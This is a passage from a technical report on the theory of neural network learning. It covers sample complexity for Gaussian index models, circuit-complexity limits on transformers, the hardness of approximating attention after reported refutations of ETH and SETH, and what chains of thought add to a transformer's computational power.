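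| Learner, with d = 1,000 | z³ − 3z | z²e^(−z²) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d = 1,000 | d = 1,000 |
| Best statistical query algorithm | d = 1,000 | d² = 1 million |
| Best learner limited to correlations | d^1.5 ≈ 31,600 | d² = 1 million |
| One-pass gradient descent | d² = 1 million | d³ = 1 billion |

### What a second look at the same batch adds

Ordinary gradient descent does not cube or threshold the labels, so for some time the correlational bound looked like its limit. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed that two steps on the same batch are enough to get past it.

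Take one neuron with output σ(w·x), start from w = 0, and follow only the part of the gradient that involves the label. The first step adds to w a multiple of y_i·x_i for every example i in the batch. When example i comes round again, the neuron's input w·x_i contains that multiple of y_i|x_i|². Since |x_i|² is close to d, a suitable step size makes this term a fixed multiple c of the label y_i. The other examples contribute mostly noise, because random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. Leaving that noise aside, the second step adds a multiple of

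y_i · σ′(c·y_i) · x_i,

which is a nonlinear function of the label times the input. If σ′ has a quadratic part, the sum includes y_i³·x_i, and its average points along w*. On a fresh example, w·x contains no copy of the label, and the second step is as uninformative as the first.

Dandi and colleagues simulated a single ReLU neuron with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. For the target function z³ − 3z, they found a clear overlap with the hidden direction w* after two steps on a reused batch, but none with fresh batches. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, they found no overlap with either method. This function is even, so w* and −w* produce identical labels, and no transformation of the label can distinguish them. Like most even functions, it can still be learned from roughly d examples, but not in a fixed number of steps.

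Finding an overlap with the hidden direction does not guarantee a low test error. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that, for polynomial link functions, a two-layer network trained with reused batches reaches a small test error from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof trains the layers one after the other and gives each neuron its own polynomial activation, which nobody does in practice, but their experiment used 1,024 ordinary ReLU neurons. When the link function was z³ − 3z, training for 16,384 steps on one fixed batch gave a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass training found no overlap even when the number of examples was on the order of d².

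### Functions with a high generative exponent

For k* above 2, Lee and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee of about d^(k*−1) examples. For z²e^(−z²) with d = 1,000, that is a billion examples, while the best statistical query algorithm needs a million. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* with a gradient-based method for two-layer networks that combines label transformations with deliberate perturbations of the weights. The method needs about d^(k*/2) examples for every k* of 2 or more. In their experiment on z²e^(−z²), the number of examples grew roughly as d², as predicted. If w* has only s nonzero entries, with s well below √d, about s^(k*) examples are enough. With ten nonzero entries, that is roughly 10,000 examples instead of a million. These results show what gradients can do in a well-designed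 procedure, but they are little evidence about standard training.

A gap remains between d and d^(k*/2) examples, and narrowing it takes much more computation. Tests that are polynomials of degree D in the data take about d^D time. For k* = 4, the best of them need about d²/D examples, so halving the number of examples roughly squares the running time. Damian and colleagues believe this is the true trade-off, though extending it to every fast algorithm requires an unproved conjecture about low-degree polynomials. The conjecture also has to exclude problems without noise, because lattice algorithms can recover w* from far fewer examples for some periodic link functions when the labels are exact, much as Gaussian elimination does for parity. For noisy labels, earlier work found a periodic link function that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from any number of examples, if a standard cryptographic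 assumption holds.

### Several directions, learned in order

In a multi-index model the label depends on a few hidden directions, or on a few hidden bits, z₁ to z_r. Some of them may be easy to find only after others. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the leap. For bits, write the target as a sum of products, put the products in some order, and count how many new bits each one introduces. The leap is the largest count in the best possible order. For example,

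z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇

has leap 4, because its three terms introduce one, two and four new bits. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the bits and each new direction counts with its degree, so with one direction the leap is just the information exponent.

A target with leap 1, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ from the parity section, is called a staircase because a network can learn it one bit at a time. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on 100-bit inputs. The target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the previous one. The test error fell in stages, with a long plateau before the network learned each new product.

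"SGD learning on neural networks: leap complexity and saddle-to-saddle dynamics" conjectures that one-pass gradient descent takes about d^(leap−1) steps when the leap is at least 2, and about d steps for a staircase. The paper proves a version of this for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, a restricted family of targets and a modified training procedure. If the conjecture is right, an easier term in the target can greatly reduce the number of steps. A product of six bits would take about d⁵ steps on its own, but about d² steps if the target also contained the product of the first three bits. At d = 1,000, that is about a billion times fewer steps.

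Abbe and colleagues also conjectured that reusing examples could lower the requirement only to d^(leap/2). The two-step result of Dandi and colleagues disproved this, since it covers several directions as well as one. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) then extended the generative exponent to several directions. The paper's algorithm finds some directions, treats them as part of the label, and uses the enlarged label to look for more. The number of examples it needs grows with d as slowly as low-degree polynomial methods allow. The sign of a product of r Gaussian directions, the closest analogue of parity, needs about d^(r/2) examples. Any polynomial or ReLU network that depends on a fixed number of directions needs only about d examples, however deep the network is.

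That last result is consistent with Qian's theorem that small ReLU networks can be impossible to learn quickly, because Qian's networks grow with the dimension d, while the network here stays fixed as d increases. The "about d" also omits a constant that can be exponential in the number of directions.

### How far Gaussian data can inform claims about real data

Nobody can compute these exponents for images or text, where the inputs are not Gaussian and the link function is unknown. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over to such data than the rates. For instance, the argument for reusing batches requires only that the weights already contain some information about an example when the network trains on it. Dandi and colleagues point out that real datasets are full of near-duplicates, so a single pass may have the same effect as reusing batches. In that case, the d^(k−1) bound for one-pass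 training would be too pessimistic for real data.

High generative exponents also look like a poor model of natural tasks, because they depend on exact cancellations. With z²e^(−z²), almost every label is consistent with two values of z², one above 1 and one below, and their probabilities balance so that the average of z² given the label is always 1. Changing the exponent to −1.1z² puts the largest label at z² = 0.91, so the average there is no longer 1, and k* drops from 4 to 2. *The Generative Leap* proves that almost every linear change of the inputs has this effect on any hard target. But the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of a small change, so at d = 1,000 a 1% change would probably save nothing compared with the d² examples needed without it.

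Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, find that gaps can arise in noisy data without such fine-tuning. They study link functions that are even, at a low signal-to-noise ratio λ. About d/λ examples are enough in principle, but the best algorithm in a broad iterative class needs about d/λ^β, where β is the smallest power of the link function that correlates with z² − 1. For z², β is 1 and there is no gap in the rate. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, β is 2, so at λ = 0.01 the algorithm needs about 100 times more examples than necessary, ignoring constants. The same exponent appears without much noise when the label is a sum of p such functions, each with its own direction. Telling the directions apart takes about pd examples in principle and p^β·d for the algorithm, because the directions it has not yet found act as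 noise for the others. Noise and large numbers of overlapping features are common in real data, so they are a more plausible source of difficulty than a high generative exponent.

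## What a transformer can compute in one pass, and what attention costs

Sparse parity and the single-index model show how long training can take to find suitable weights. The architecture sets further limits that hold for any weights. The fixed number of layers restricts what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. Attention also compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The theorems behind both limits rest partly on unproved assumptions.

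### Rounds of parallel work

Within a layer, a transformer processes all positions in parallel. The total work can be enormous, but hardly any of it can depend on the results of other work in the same layer. A model with 100 layers therefore does about 100 sequential rounds of work per pass, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

Many tasks that look serial need only a few rounds. Following the light bulb from the parity section switch by switch takes one step per switch. But the bulb's final state depends only on how many of the relevant switches are on, and a single attention layer can average all the switch settings at once. So even when the obvious method takes many steps, a shortcut may put the task within a transformer's reach. To look for tasks without such a shortcut, theorists compare transformers with circuits.

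The relevant circuits consist of threshold gates, which work like the threshold units of a neural network. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length. Parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even, belongs to TC0. One layer of gates checks whether the input contains at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 ones and so on, and a second layer combines the results to get the parity. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) cites Håstad's 1986 theorem that h-layer circuits with only AND and OR gates need 2^(Ω(N^(1/(h−1)))) gates to compute the parity of N bits.

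### From transformers to threshold circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that everything a fixed-size transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC0, provided its internal numbers have O(log n) bits for a text of n tokens. Identifying one position among n tokens takes about that many bits, or roughly 20 for a million tokens.

The proof replaces computations on small inputs with lookup tables. Each position holds a fixed number of these short numbers, which makes c·log₂ n bits for some constant c. A table that lists a function's output for every setting of those bits has 2^(c·log₂ n) = n^c rows, which is polynomial in n. A constant-depth circuit can implement this table with one AND gate to recognise each row and an OR gate for each output bit. Such circuits can compute the feedforward network and every comparison between a query and a key, whatever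 formulas they use. Only the averaging step in attention combines information from all n positions. It adds up n short numbers, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. Each layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size, and so does a fixed stack of layers.

For a real model the constant c is huge, so nobody would build this circuit. The theorem describes what happens when the text grows and the model does not. It is also close to the best possible. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that fixed-depth transformers compute exactly the problems in TC0 if the input is padded with a polynomial number of blank tokens, which add parallel workspace but no extra rounds.

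### Composing a list of permutations

Suppose five cups stand in a row and each token is an instruction for rearranging them. The task is to find the final arrangement. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a reader who follows the instructions in order has very little to remember, but needs one step per instruction. It is faster to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one instruction is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 rounds for a million.

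The class NC1 consists of the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in O(log n) layers and polynomial size. It contains all of TC0. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC1, so any problem in the class can be rewritten as a list of such permutations. Composing the list gives the permutation that moves nothing if the answer is "false", and one that moves all five objects in a single cycle if the answer is "true".

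To see how permutations can compute an AND, let one list compose to the cycle α if statement A is true and to no change if it is false. Let a second list do the same for statement B with the cycle β. Now run the first list, the second list, the first list undone and the second list undone, which gives

α β α⁻¹ β⁻¹.

If A is false, α and α⁻¹ drop out, and β and β⁻¹ cancel. The same happens with the roles swapped if B is false. If both are true, all four cancel only if the order of α and β doesn't matter. If α is 1→2→3→4→5→1 and β is 1→3→5→4→2→1, applied from left to right, the order does matter, and the result is 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is another five-cycle, so it can again stand for "true". A NOT needs only one extra fixed permutation. Each layer of the original circuit makes the list about four times as long, so O(log n) layers give a length of 4^(O(log n)), which is polynomial in n. The construction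 fails with four or fewer objects because repeating it eventually produces only the permutation that moves nothing. Threshold circuits can compose permutations of four or fewer objects in constant depth.

If a fixed transformer could compose five-object permutations correctly for every n, all of NC1 would therefore lie inside TC0. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody had proved it by 10 August 2026, when the maintainer of *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, last checked. The conclusion that transformers cannot do this task for every n depends on that unproved belief.

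### How far away a proof is

Proving that TC0 differs from NC1 would take a lower bound on circuit size that is larger than every polynomial, at every constant depth. Known bounds are far weaker. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, report that for circuits with two layers of threshold gates, the best known lower bound for a function computable in polynomial time is about n^1.5 gates. They raised the best bound to about n^2.5, but only for some function in a much larger class, which includes problems that take exponential time.

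Counting wires instead of gates gives bounds at every depth, but these bounds shrink quickly as depth grows. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that threshold circuits of depth d need about n^(1+c^(−d)) wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. At depth 5, with a million inputs and constants ignored, this is only 19% more wires than inputs. Yet *TC0 wires* reports that even a bound of this form would prove that TC0 and NC1 differ, if it held for an NC1-complete function and for every c above 1.

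One obstacle to proving lower bounds for constant-depth threshold circuits (TC0) is cryptographic. These circuits can apparently compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. The usual way to prove a lower bound is to find a recognisable property that random functions have and functions computed by small circuits lack. For TC0, such a property would give a way to break those pseudorandom functions.

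### Limits that assume nothing

Some limits on transformers can be proved without any assumption by counting the bits that attention can carry, regardless of how much computation the model does with them. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies this idea to function composition. Suppose a text gives the mother and the birthplace of each of n people, then asks where Ada's mother was born. If g maps each person to their mother and f maps each person to their birthplace, the answer is f(g(Ada)).

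A transformer layer runs several attention steps side by side, called heads. In a model with only one layer, each head delivers a weighted average to the final position, where the question ends. The tokens that describe f contribute d numbers to this average, plus one number for their total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, that makes

H(d + 1)p

bits about f. No token has read any other at this point, so these bits depend on f and on the question but cannot depend on g. They have to give the right answer for whichever of the n people turns out to be Ada's mother, and so they have to determine the whole of f. With n possible birthplaces, that takes n log₂ n bits.

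A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number carries 198,144 bits, which is too few once n exceeds about 14,350. Peng and colleagues also showed that a layer well below the requirement gives wrong answers on a substantial fraction of random functions and questions, not just on a few contrived inputs. Adding a second layer solves this, because the first layer can look up Ada's mother and the second can look up the mother's birthplace.

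In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the bound to decoders with any fixed number of layers. Most language models are decoders, transformers in which each position sees only earlier positions. The paper proves that a decoder with L layers can compose L functions in sequence only if its width grows as a fixed power of n. With L + 1 layers, a width that grows as a power of log n is enough. The inputs in the proof are hard because positions cannot see later ones, and a transformer in which all positions see one another solves the same task with exponentially fewer layers.

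This theorem is unconditional, but it does not settle whether a transformer can compose permutations, because it covers only narrow models and the power of n becomes very small as L increases. The argument from TC0 also covers models whose width is any polynomial in n, and no unconditional proof is known for those.

### What depth that grows with log n adds

Combining results in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, so a transformer whose depth grows at that rate avoids many of these limits. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which every position points to an earlier one and the model has to follow k successive pointers. Each layer can replace a position's pointer with the pointer held at its target, so the number of pointers followed doubles from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. A depth of log₂ k + 2, rounded down, is enough, so 11 layers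 can follow 1,000 pointers. Doubling works in a decoder here because every pointer leads to an earlier position, which the decoder can attend to.

They also proved that transformers of moderate width need a depth of order log k, but this lower bound assumes a conjecture from distributed computing. Under that conjecture, a network of machines with limited memory needs about log n rounds of messages to distinguish one ring of n points from two rings of n/2 points each.

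Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that depth proportional to log n suffices for every task that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do by reading the text once, such as composing permutations. The same depth is enough to decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected. Extra width is no substitute, since a fixed-depth model of polynomial width is still in TC0. When they trained transformers on the finite-memory tasks, the depth needed closely matched the theory.

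Composing a million permutations in pairs takes 20 rounds, and a current model with 100 layers has five times that many layers, so the TC0 theorem gives no reason to expect it to fail at that length. The theorem shows that a fixed design must fail on long enough sequences if TC0 and NC1 differ. Training may fail to find the pairwise method at much shorter lengths, but that is a limit on what the model learns rather than on what it can compute.

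Other tasks probably need far more rounds. For instance, the obvious way to find the output of an arbitrary circuit is to evaluate it one layer at a time. Theorists believe that no parallel method can do it in a number of rounds bounded by a power of log n, though this too is unproved. A language model can get the extra rounds by writing intermediate results and reading them back. Its opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation it can do without such a readable step.

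### Why attention takes n² steps, and when it need not

For a text of n tokens, say a million, each attention head compares n queries with up to n keys. A query q and a key k are each lists of d numbers, and the weight on the key is proportional to exp(q·k/d). The input and output contain only about nd numbers each, which gives some reason to hope for a method that avoids most of the n² comparisons. Theorists call a method truly subquadratic if it takes O(n^(2−ε)) steps for some fixed ε > 0.

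Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, found that how fast attention can be approximated depends on B, the largest entry allowed in a query or key. The score q·k/d is at most B², where d is the dimension of the queries and keys. If d is of order log n for a sequence of length n, and B² grows more slowly than log n, the exponential varies little enough for a low-degree polynomial to approximate it. Each term of the polynomial is the product of a factor that depends only on the query and one that depends only on the key, so the algorithm can sum the key factors once and reuse the sums for all queries. The running time is only slightly more than linear in n, and the error shrinks faster than any chosen power of 1/n.

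Once B² reaches the order of log n, a single key can outweigh all the others together. Alman and Song proved that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) holds, no truly subquadratic method can then keep its error below n^(−C) on every input, where C is some large constant. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that this did not rule out a linear-time algorithm whose error never exceeds n^(−100), which would be as good as exact in practice.

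### Using attention to find close pairs

In September 2026, Haverbeck and colleagues closed this gap. If all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2. They proved that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs when d is of order log n and B is of order √(log n). Under the same conditions, no such algorithm can guarantee a smaller relative error than an output of all zeros achieves.

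Both proofs start from the closest pair problem. Given two sets of n binary vectors, the task is to find a pair, one from each set, that differs in nearly as few places as possible. Rubinstein proved in 2018 that, under SETH, there is some ε > 0 for which no truly subquadratic method can come within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest distance. The reduction turns the first set into queries and the second into keys, encoded so that the score rises as the distance falls.

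An attention algorithm returns only weighted averages, not individual scores. Haverbeck and colleagues get around this by adding dummy keys with a fixed score. Genuine keys have value 1 and dummies have value 0, so each output is the share of attention that goes to genuine keys. Suppose there are 1,000 keys of each kind, and each dummy has score 0 and therefore weight 1. Suppose also that a genuine key has score 14 if it is closer than some threshold and −14 if it is not. One close key weighs about 1.2 million, compared with 1,000 for all the dummies, so the output is at least 0.999. If all the genuine keys are distant, their combined weight is less than 0.001 and the output is practically zero. Even an approximation with an error of 0.49 distinguishes the two cases. Repeating the test with a logarithmic number of thresholds finds an approximately closest pair.

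The example also explains the condition on B. One key can outweigh n others only if its score exceeds theirs by more than ln n, and scores can be that large only if B² is of order log n.

During text generation, the keys stay in memory while new queries arrive one at a time, and engineers often reorganise the stored keys to speed up later queries. Haverbeck and colleagues proved that this doesn't help in the worst case either. If an algorithm could prepare g keys in g^k steps and then answer each query in g^(1−q) steps, someone with n keys could split them into n/g groups and prepare all the groups in n·g^(k−1) steps, which is truly subquadratic if g is a small enough power of n. Answering n queries against every group would then take n²/g^q steps, which is also truly subquadratic. The researchers also proved that it is hard to do the easier task of picking out a small set of keys that receives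 a constant fraction of the attention, even if a single key is certain to receive that much.

All of this concerns guarantees that hold for every possible input. Fast approximations can still work well on ordinary text, though the theorem doesn't predict how often they make errors on it.

### How the exponential time hypotheses fell

SETH is about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true/false variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause, such as "a or not b or c", has at most k variables. Exhaustive search tries 2^n settings. According to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), an algorithm from 1985 solves 3-SAT in about 1.618^n steps. Later algorithms lowered the base, but the time remained exponential.

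In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that the base of the exponential running time for 3-SAT cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. SETH is the stronger hypothesis that the base for k-SAT approaches 2 as k grows, which would make exhaustive search nearly optimal for long clauses. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found such refutations in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms for every fixed k as

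2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The factor that multiplies n tends to zero, which is all a refutation requires, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97 at a million variables, not counting the constant hidden in the O. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out where the algorithm starts to differ from exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Szeider also checked the computer-verified statement and found that it expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still subexponential.

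Anthropic's algorithm becomes useful at smaller sizes, but these are still far too large to be practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same type can run faster than existing methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The refutations therefore haven't made any formula that fits in a computer easier to solve, but they do invalidate the premise of every theorem that assumes ETH or SETH.

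### What survives

Many results based on ETH need only a small change. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt introduced in 1990. It states that no algorithm can decide whether a formula of length L is satisfiable in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. For a graph problem on n vertices such as 3-colouring, ETH excluded every running time of 2^(o(n)), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still excludes 2^(n^(1−ε)), which is nearly as strong.

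The attention theorem cannot be rescued in this way, because its proof starts with an exponentially large translation. Ryan Williams showed in 2005 how to turn satisfiability into a problem about orthogonal vectors. His method splits the n variables into two halves and lists all 2^(n/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting makes the clause true and 1 if not. The formula has a solution exactly when some vector from the first list is orthogonal to some vector from the second, meaning that the two never have a 1 in the same place. With N = 2^(n/2) vectors in each list, checking all N² pairs takes 2^n steps, and a method that takes N^(2−ε) steps would beat exhaustive search on the original formula.

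An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in time proportional to N would still take about 2^(n/2) steps to solve satisfiability. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is consistent with that running time, so it cannot rule out fast attention.

The reductions run from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors, then to closest pairs, then to attention. A fast attention algorithm would have given a fast satisfiability algorithm, but not the reverse, so the refutation of SETH yields no faster way to compute attention. The theorem of Haverbeck and colleagues is still formally correct, but its premise is false, so it implies nothing about attention. The reduction from closest pairs to attention does not depend on SETH and remains valid.

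The attention bound can rest on the orthogonal vectors hypothesis instead of SETH. This hypothesis states that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm finds an orthogonal pair among n vectors of length c·log n in n^(2−ε) steps. It can replace SETH because Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams (2019) proved, in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, that a truly subquadratic algorithm for this problem exists exactly when one exists for approximate closest pair.

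| Assumption | What it asserts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 3-SAT takes exponential time | Refuted in October |
| SETH | k-SAT takes nearly 2^n steps for large k | Refuted in October |
| 3SUM hypothesis | Finding three numbers that sum to zero takes about n² steps | Refuted in October |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | No 2^(L^(1−ε)) algorithm for formulas of length L | Open |
| SETH for clauses of any length | No algorithm polynomial in the number of clauses and much faster than 2^n | Open |
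| Orthogonal vectors hypothesis | Finding an orthogonal pair takes about n² steps | Open |
| TC0 ≠ NC1 | Constant-depth threshold circuits cannot compose permutations of five objects | Open when last checked in August |

The cryptographic assumptions from earlier in this report, about RSA, lattices and noisy parities, do not depend on SETH and are unaffected.

It is less clear than it was how much confidence the orthogonal vectors hypothesis deserves. Until October its main support was SETH. The version of SETH for clauses of any length would still support it, but only for longer vectors than the attention theorem uses, because the vectors in Williams's reduction have one entry per clause. In the hypothesis's favour, the best known algorithm for vectors of length c·log n still takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, which approaches n² as c grows. Chukhin noted in November that nobody knew how to use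 the new satisfiability algorithms to solve orthogonal vectors faster. Chukhin also proved, without any assumption, that constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve the problem for vectors whose length is a suitable power of log n. Exhaustive search can be written as a circuit of this kind with three layers. But such circuits can't compute parity efficiently either, so this lower bound is weak evidence about algorithms in general.

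A related hypothesis has been refuted, which is a reason for caution. Researchers had long believed that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers among n that sum to zero, takes about n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solve it in O(n^1.9992) time with an algorithm that an Anthropic model discovered. The algorithm relies on a faster method for a problem about triangles in sparse graphs, which many had considered among the most reliably hard in the field. 3SUM reduces to this triangle problem, so the faster method also solves 3SUM faster, and it led to improvements for many other problems. Orthogonal vectors was not among them, but the speed-up comes from computing only selected entries of a matrix product, and attention, too, needs only a summary of a large matrix of scores.

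## Chains of thought: what written steps add and how they are learned

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence in one forward pass, but a language model runs a new pass for every token it writes. Its chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer and reads back as input. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore do up to 100,000 layers of work in sequence. The written token is the only link from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next.

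### One token per step

A fixed transformer probably cannot compose lists of permutations of every length in one pass, but a chain of thought makes the task simple. After each instruction, the model writes down the current arrangement of the five cups. The next step combines one of 120 arrangements with one of 120 instructions, and a small feedforward network can store all 14,400 results. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 written tokens.

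*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to every Boolean circuit. The model writes the gates' outputs one at a time, with each gate after its inputs. The position encoding, a list of numbers that marks each token's place in the text, also stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, and the feedforward network computes the AND, OR or NOT. A circuit with T gates takes about T tokens, however deep it is.

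That construction needs new position encodings for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, built a single transformer that works at every length by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which uses a tape for memory. Each token records one machine step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. To read the tape, which it never stores, the transformer adds up past movements to find the current position, then looks for the latest step that wrote something there. A problem that takes t machine steps thus takes about t tokens. Conversely, a conventional computer can run the transformer for t tokens on an input of length n in roughly n² + t² steps. Together, these results imply that chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time,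 the class called P.

The proof uses an idealised attention that spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) gives the first proof for softmax attention, which real models use, by simulating machines that have counters instead of a tape.

| Length of chain, for n input tokens | What a fixed transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC0 |
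| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every task that needs only a fixed, finite memory |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a computer can solve |

Short chains add little power because a parallel circuit can try all of them at once. With a vocabulary of two symbols, there are 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. The circuit checks whether every token in each chain is the one the model would have produced, and outputs the answer from the chain that passes. A chain of c·log₂ n tokens has n^c possible versions, so the circuit stays polynomial in size and constant in depth. A chain of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which is too many to check this way. The claim that longer chains add power still depends on unproved assumptions such as TC0 ≠ NC1.

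Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose permutations. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. With a chain, the models solved the task. A chain also provides more labels during training, so they ran a control in which the model had to predict the partial results but could not read them back. The control model did not solve the task, so the benefit came from rereading the partial results and not just from the extra labels.

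*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the limit from worst-case inputs to typical ones. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of passes does appreciably better than guessing on long random lists drawn from a certain 60 of the 120 permutations. When the researchers erased the chains of small trained models, accuracy fell to chance, as predicted. Erasing the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. The drop shows that these models relied on their chains, but not that every model would have to, because nobody knows how many of those problems a single pass could solve.

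### How long a chain has to be

Upper bounds on the chain length a task needs come from explicit constructions. Lower bounds are harder to prove, and the existing ones hold for simplified transformers. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. It proves that such a model needs a chain whose length is proportional to N to compute the parity of N bits.

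The proof fixes a fraction of the input bits so that they attract the attention heads. Each internal value then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits, so fixing a constant number of further bits per written token determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain were much shorter than the input, many bits would still be free. But flipping any one of them would change the parity, so the answer could not already be determined. A chain that computes parity therefore can't be much shorter than the input.

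The same method gives linear lower bounds for the median of N numbers and for the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers. For multiplication, Amiri and colleagues found a chain of about N log N tokens, well below the roughly N² that the schoolbook method needs. They also trained transformers on parities of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when the training chains contained only every third step but failed when the chains were much sparser.

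A transformer with ordinary attention, however, can in principle compute parity without a chain, because it can count the ones by averaging, but training rarely produces that solution for long inputs. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some realistic model could learn to solve these tasks with much shorter chains.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) restricts communication instead. Wherever the text is cut in two, only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of individual tokens can pass from the first part to the second at each step. Under this rule, the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to n to decide whether a list of n bits contains more ones than zeros, or whether two numbers in a list of n add up with the last one to zero (in modular arithmetic). Following k pointers takes only k tokens, however long the list is. Parity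 needs no chain because one summary bit is enough, whereas under hard attention it needs a chain of linear length. The tasks that need long chains therefore depend on the simplification used, and neither set of theorems applies directly to a real model.

Experiments give some support to the linear bounds. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, on problems with up to 101 items. Its accuracy fell to chance without reasoning but was nearly perfect with it, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the number of items. On two of the three tasks, written chains of 50 or 100 words weren't enough for the larger problems, but 200 words were enough even at 101 items. The model's own reasoning was longer than that, so some of it was unnecessary.

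### Learning from worked steps

All these constructions choose the weights by hand, and training may not find them. Sparse parity shows how large the difference can be between what a network can compute and what it can learn. With 32 secret positions among 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidate sets. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) breaks the problem into pairs. The training data first gives the parity of each pair of secret bits, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer.

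This makes 31 steps, each the product of two values already in the text. There are 2,016 possible pairs at the first step and about 97,000 over all 31 steps. The right pair predicts the step's label perfectly and every wrong pair does no better than chance, so a modest amount of data identifies the right pair at each step.

Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network can learn the task this way with a polynomial number of examples and updates. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. On 32 bits with 16 secret positions, it learned the task easily with the intermediate labels but had learned nothing from the answers alone after two million updates. The final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at each step, so if each of 31 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

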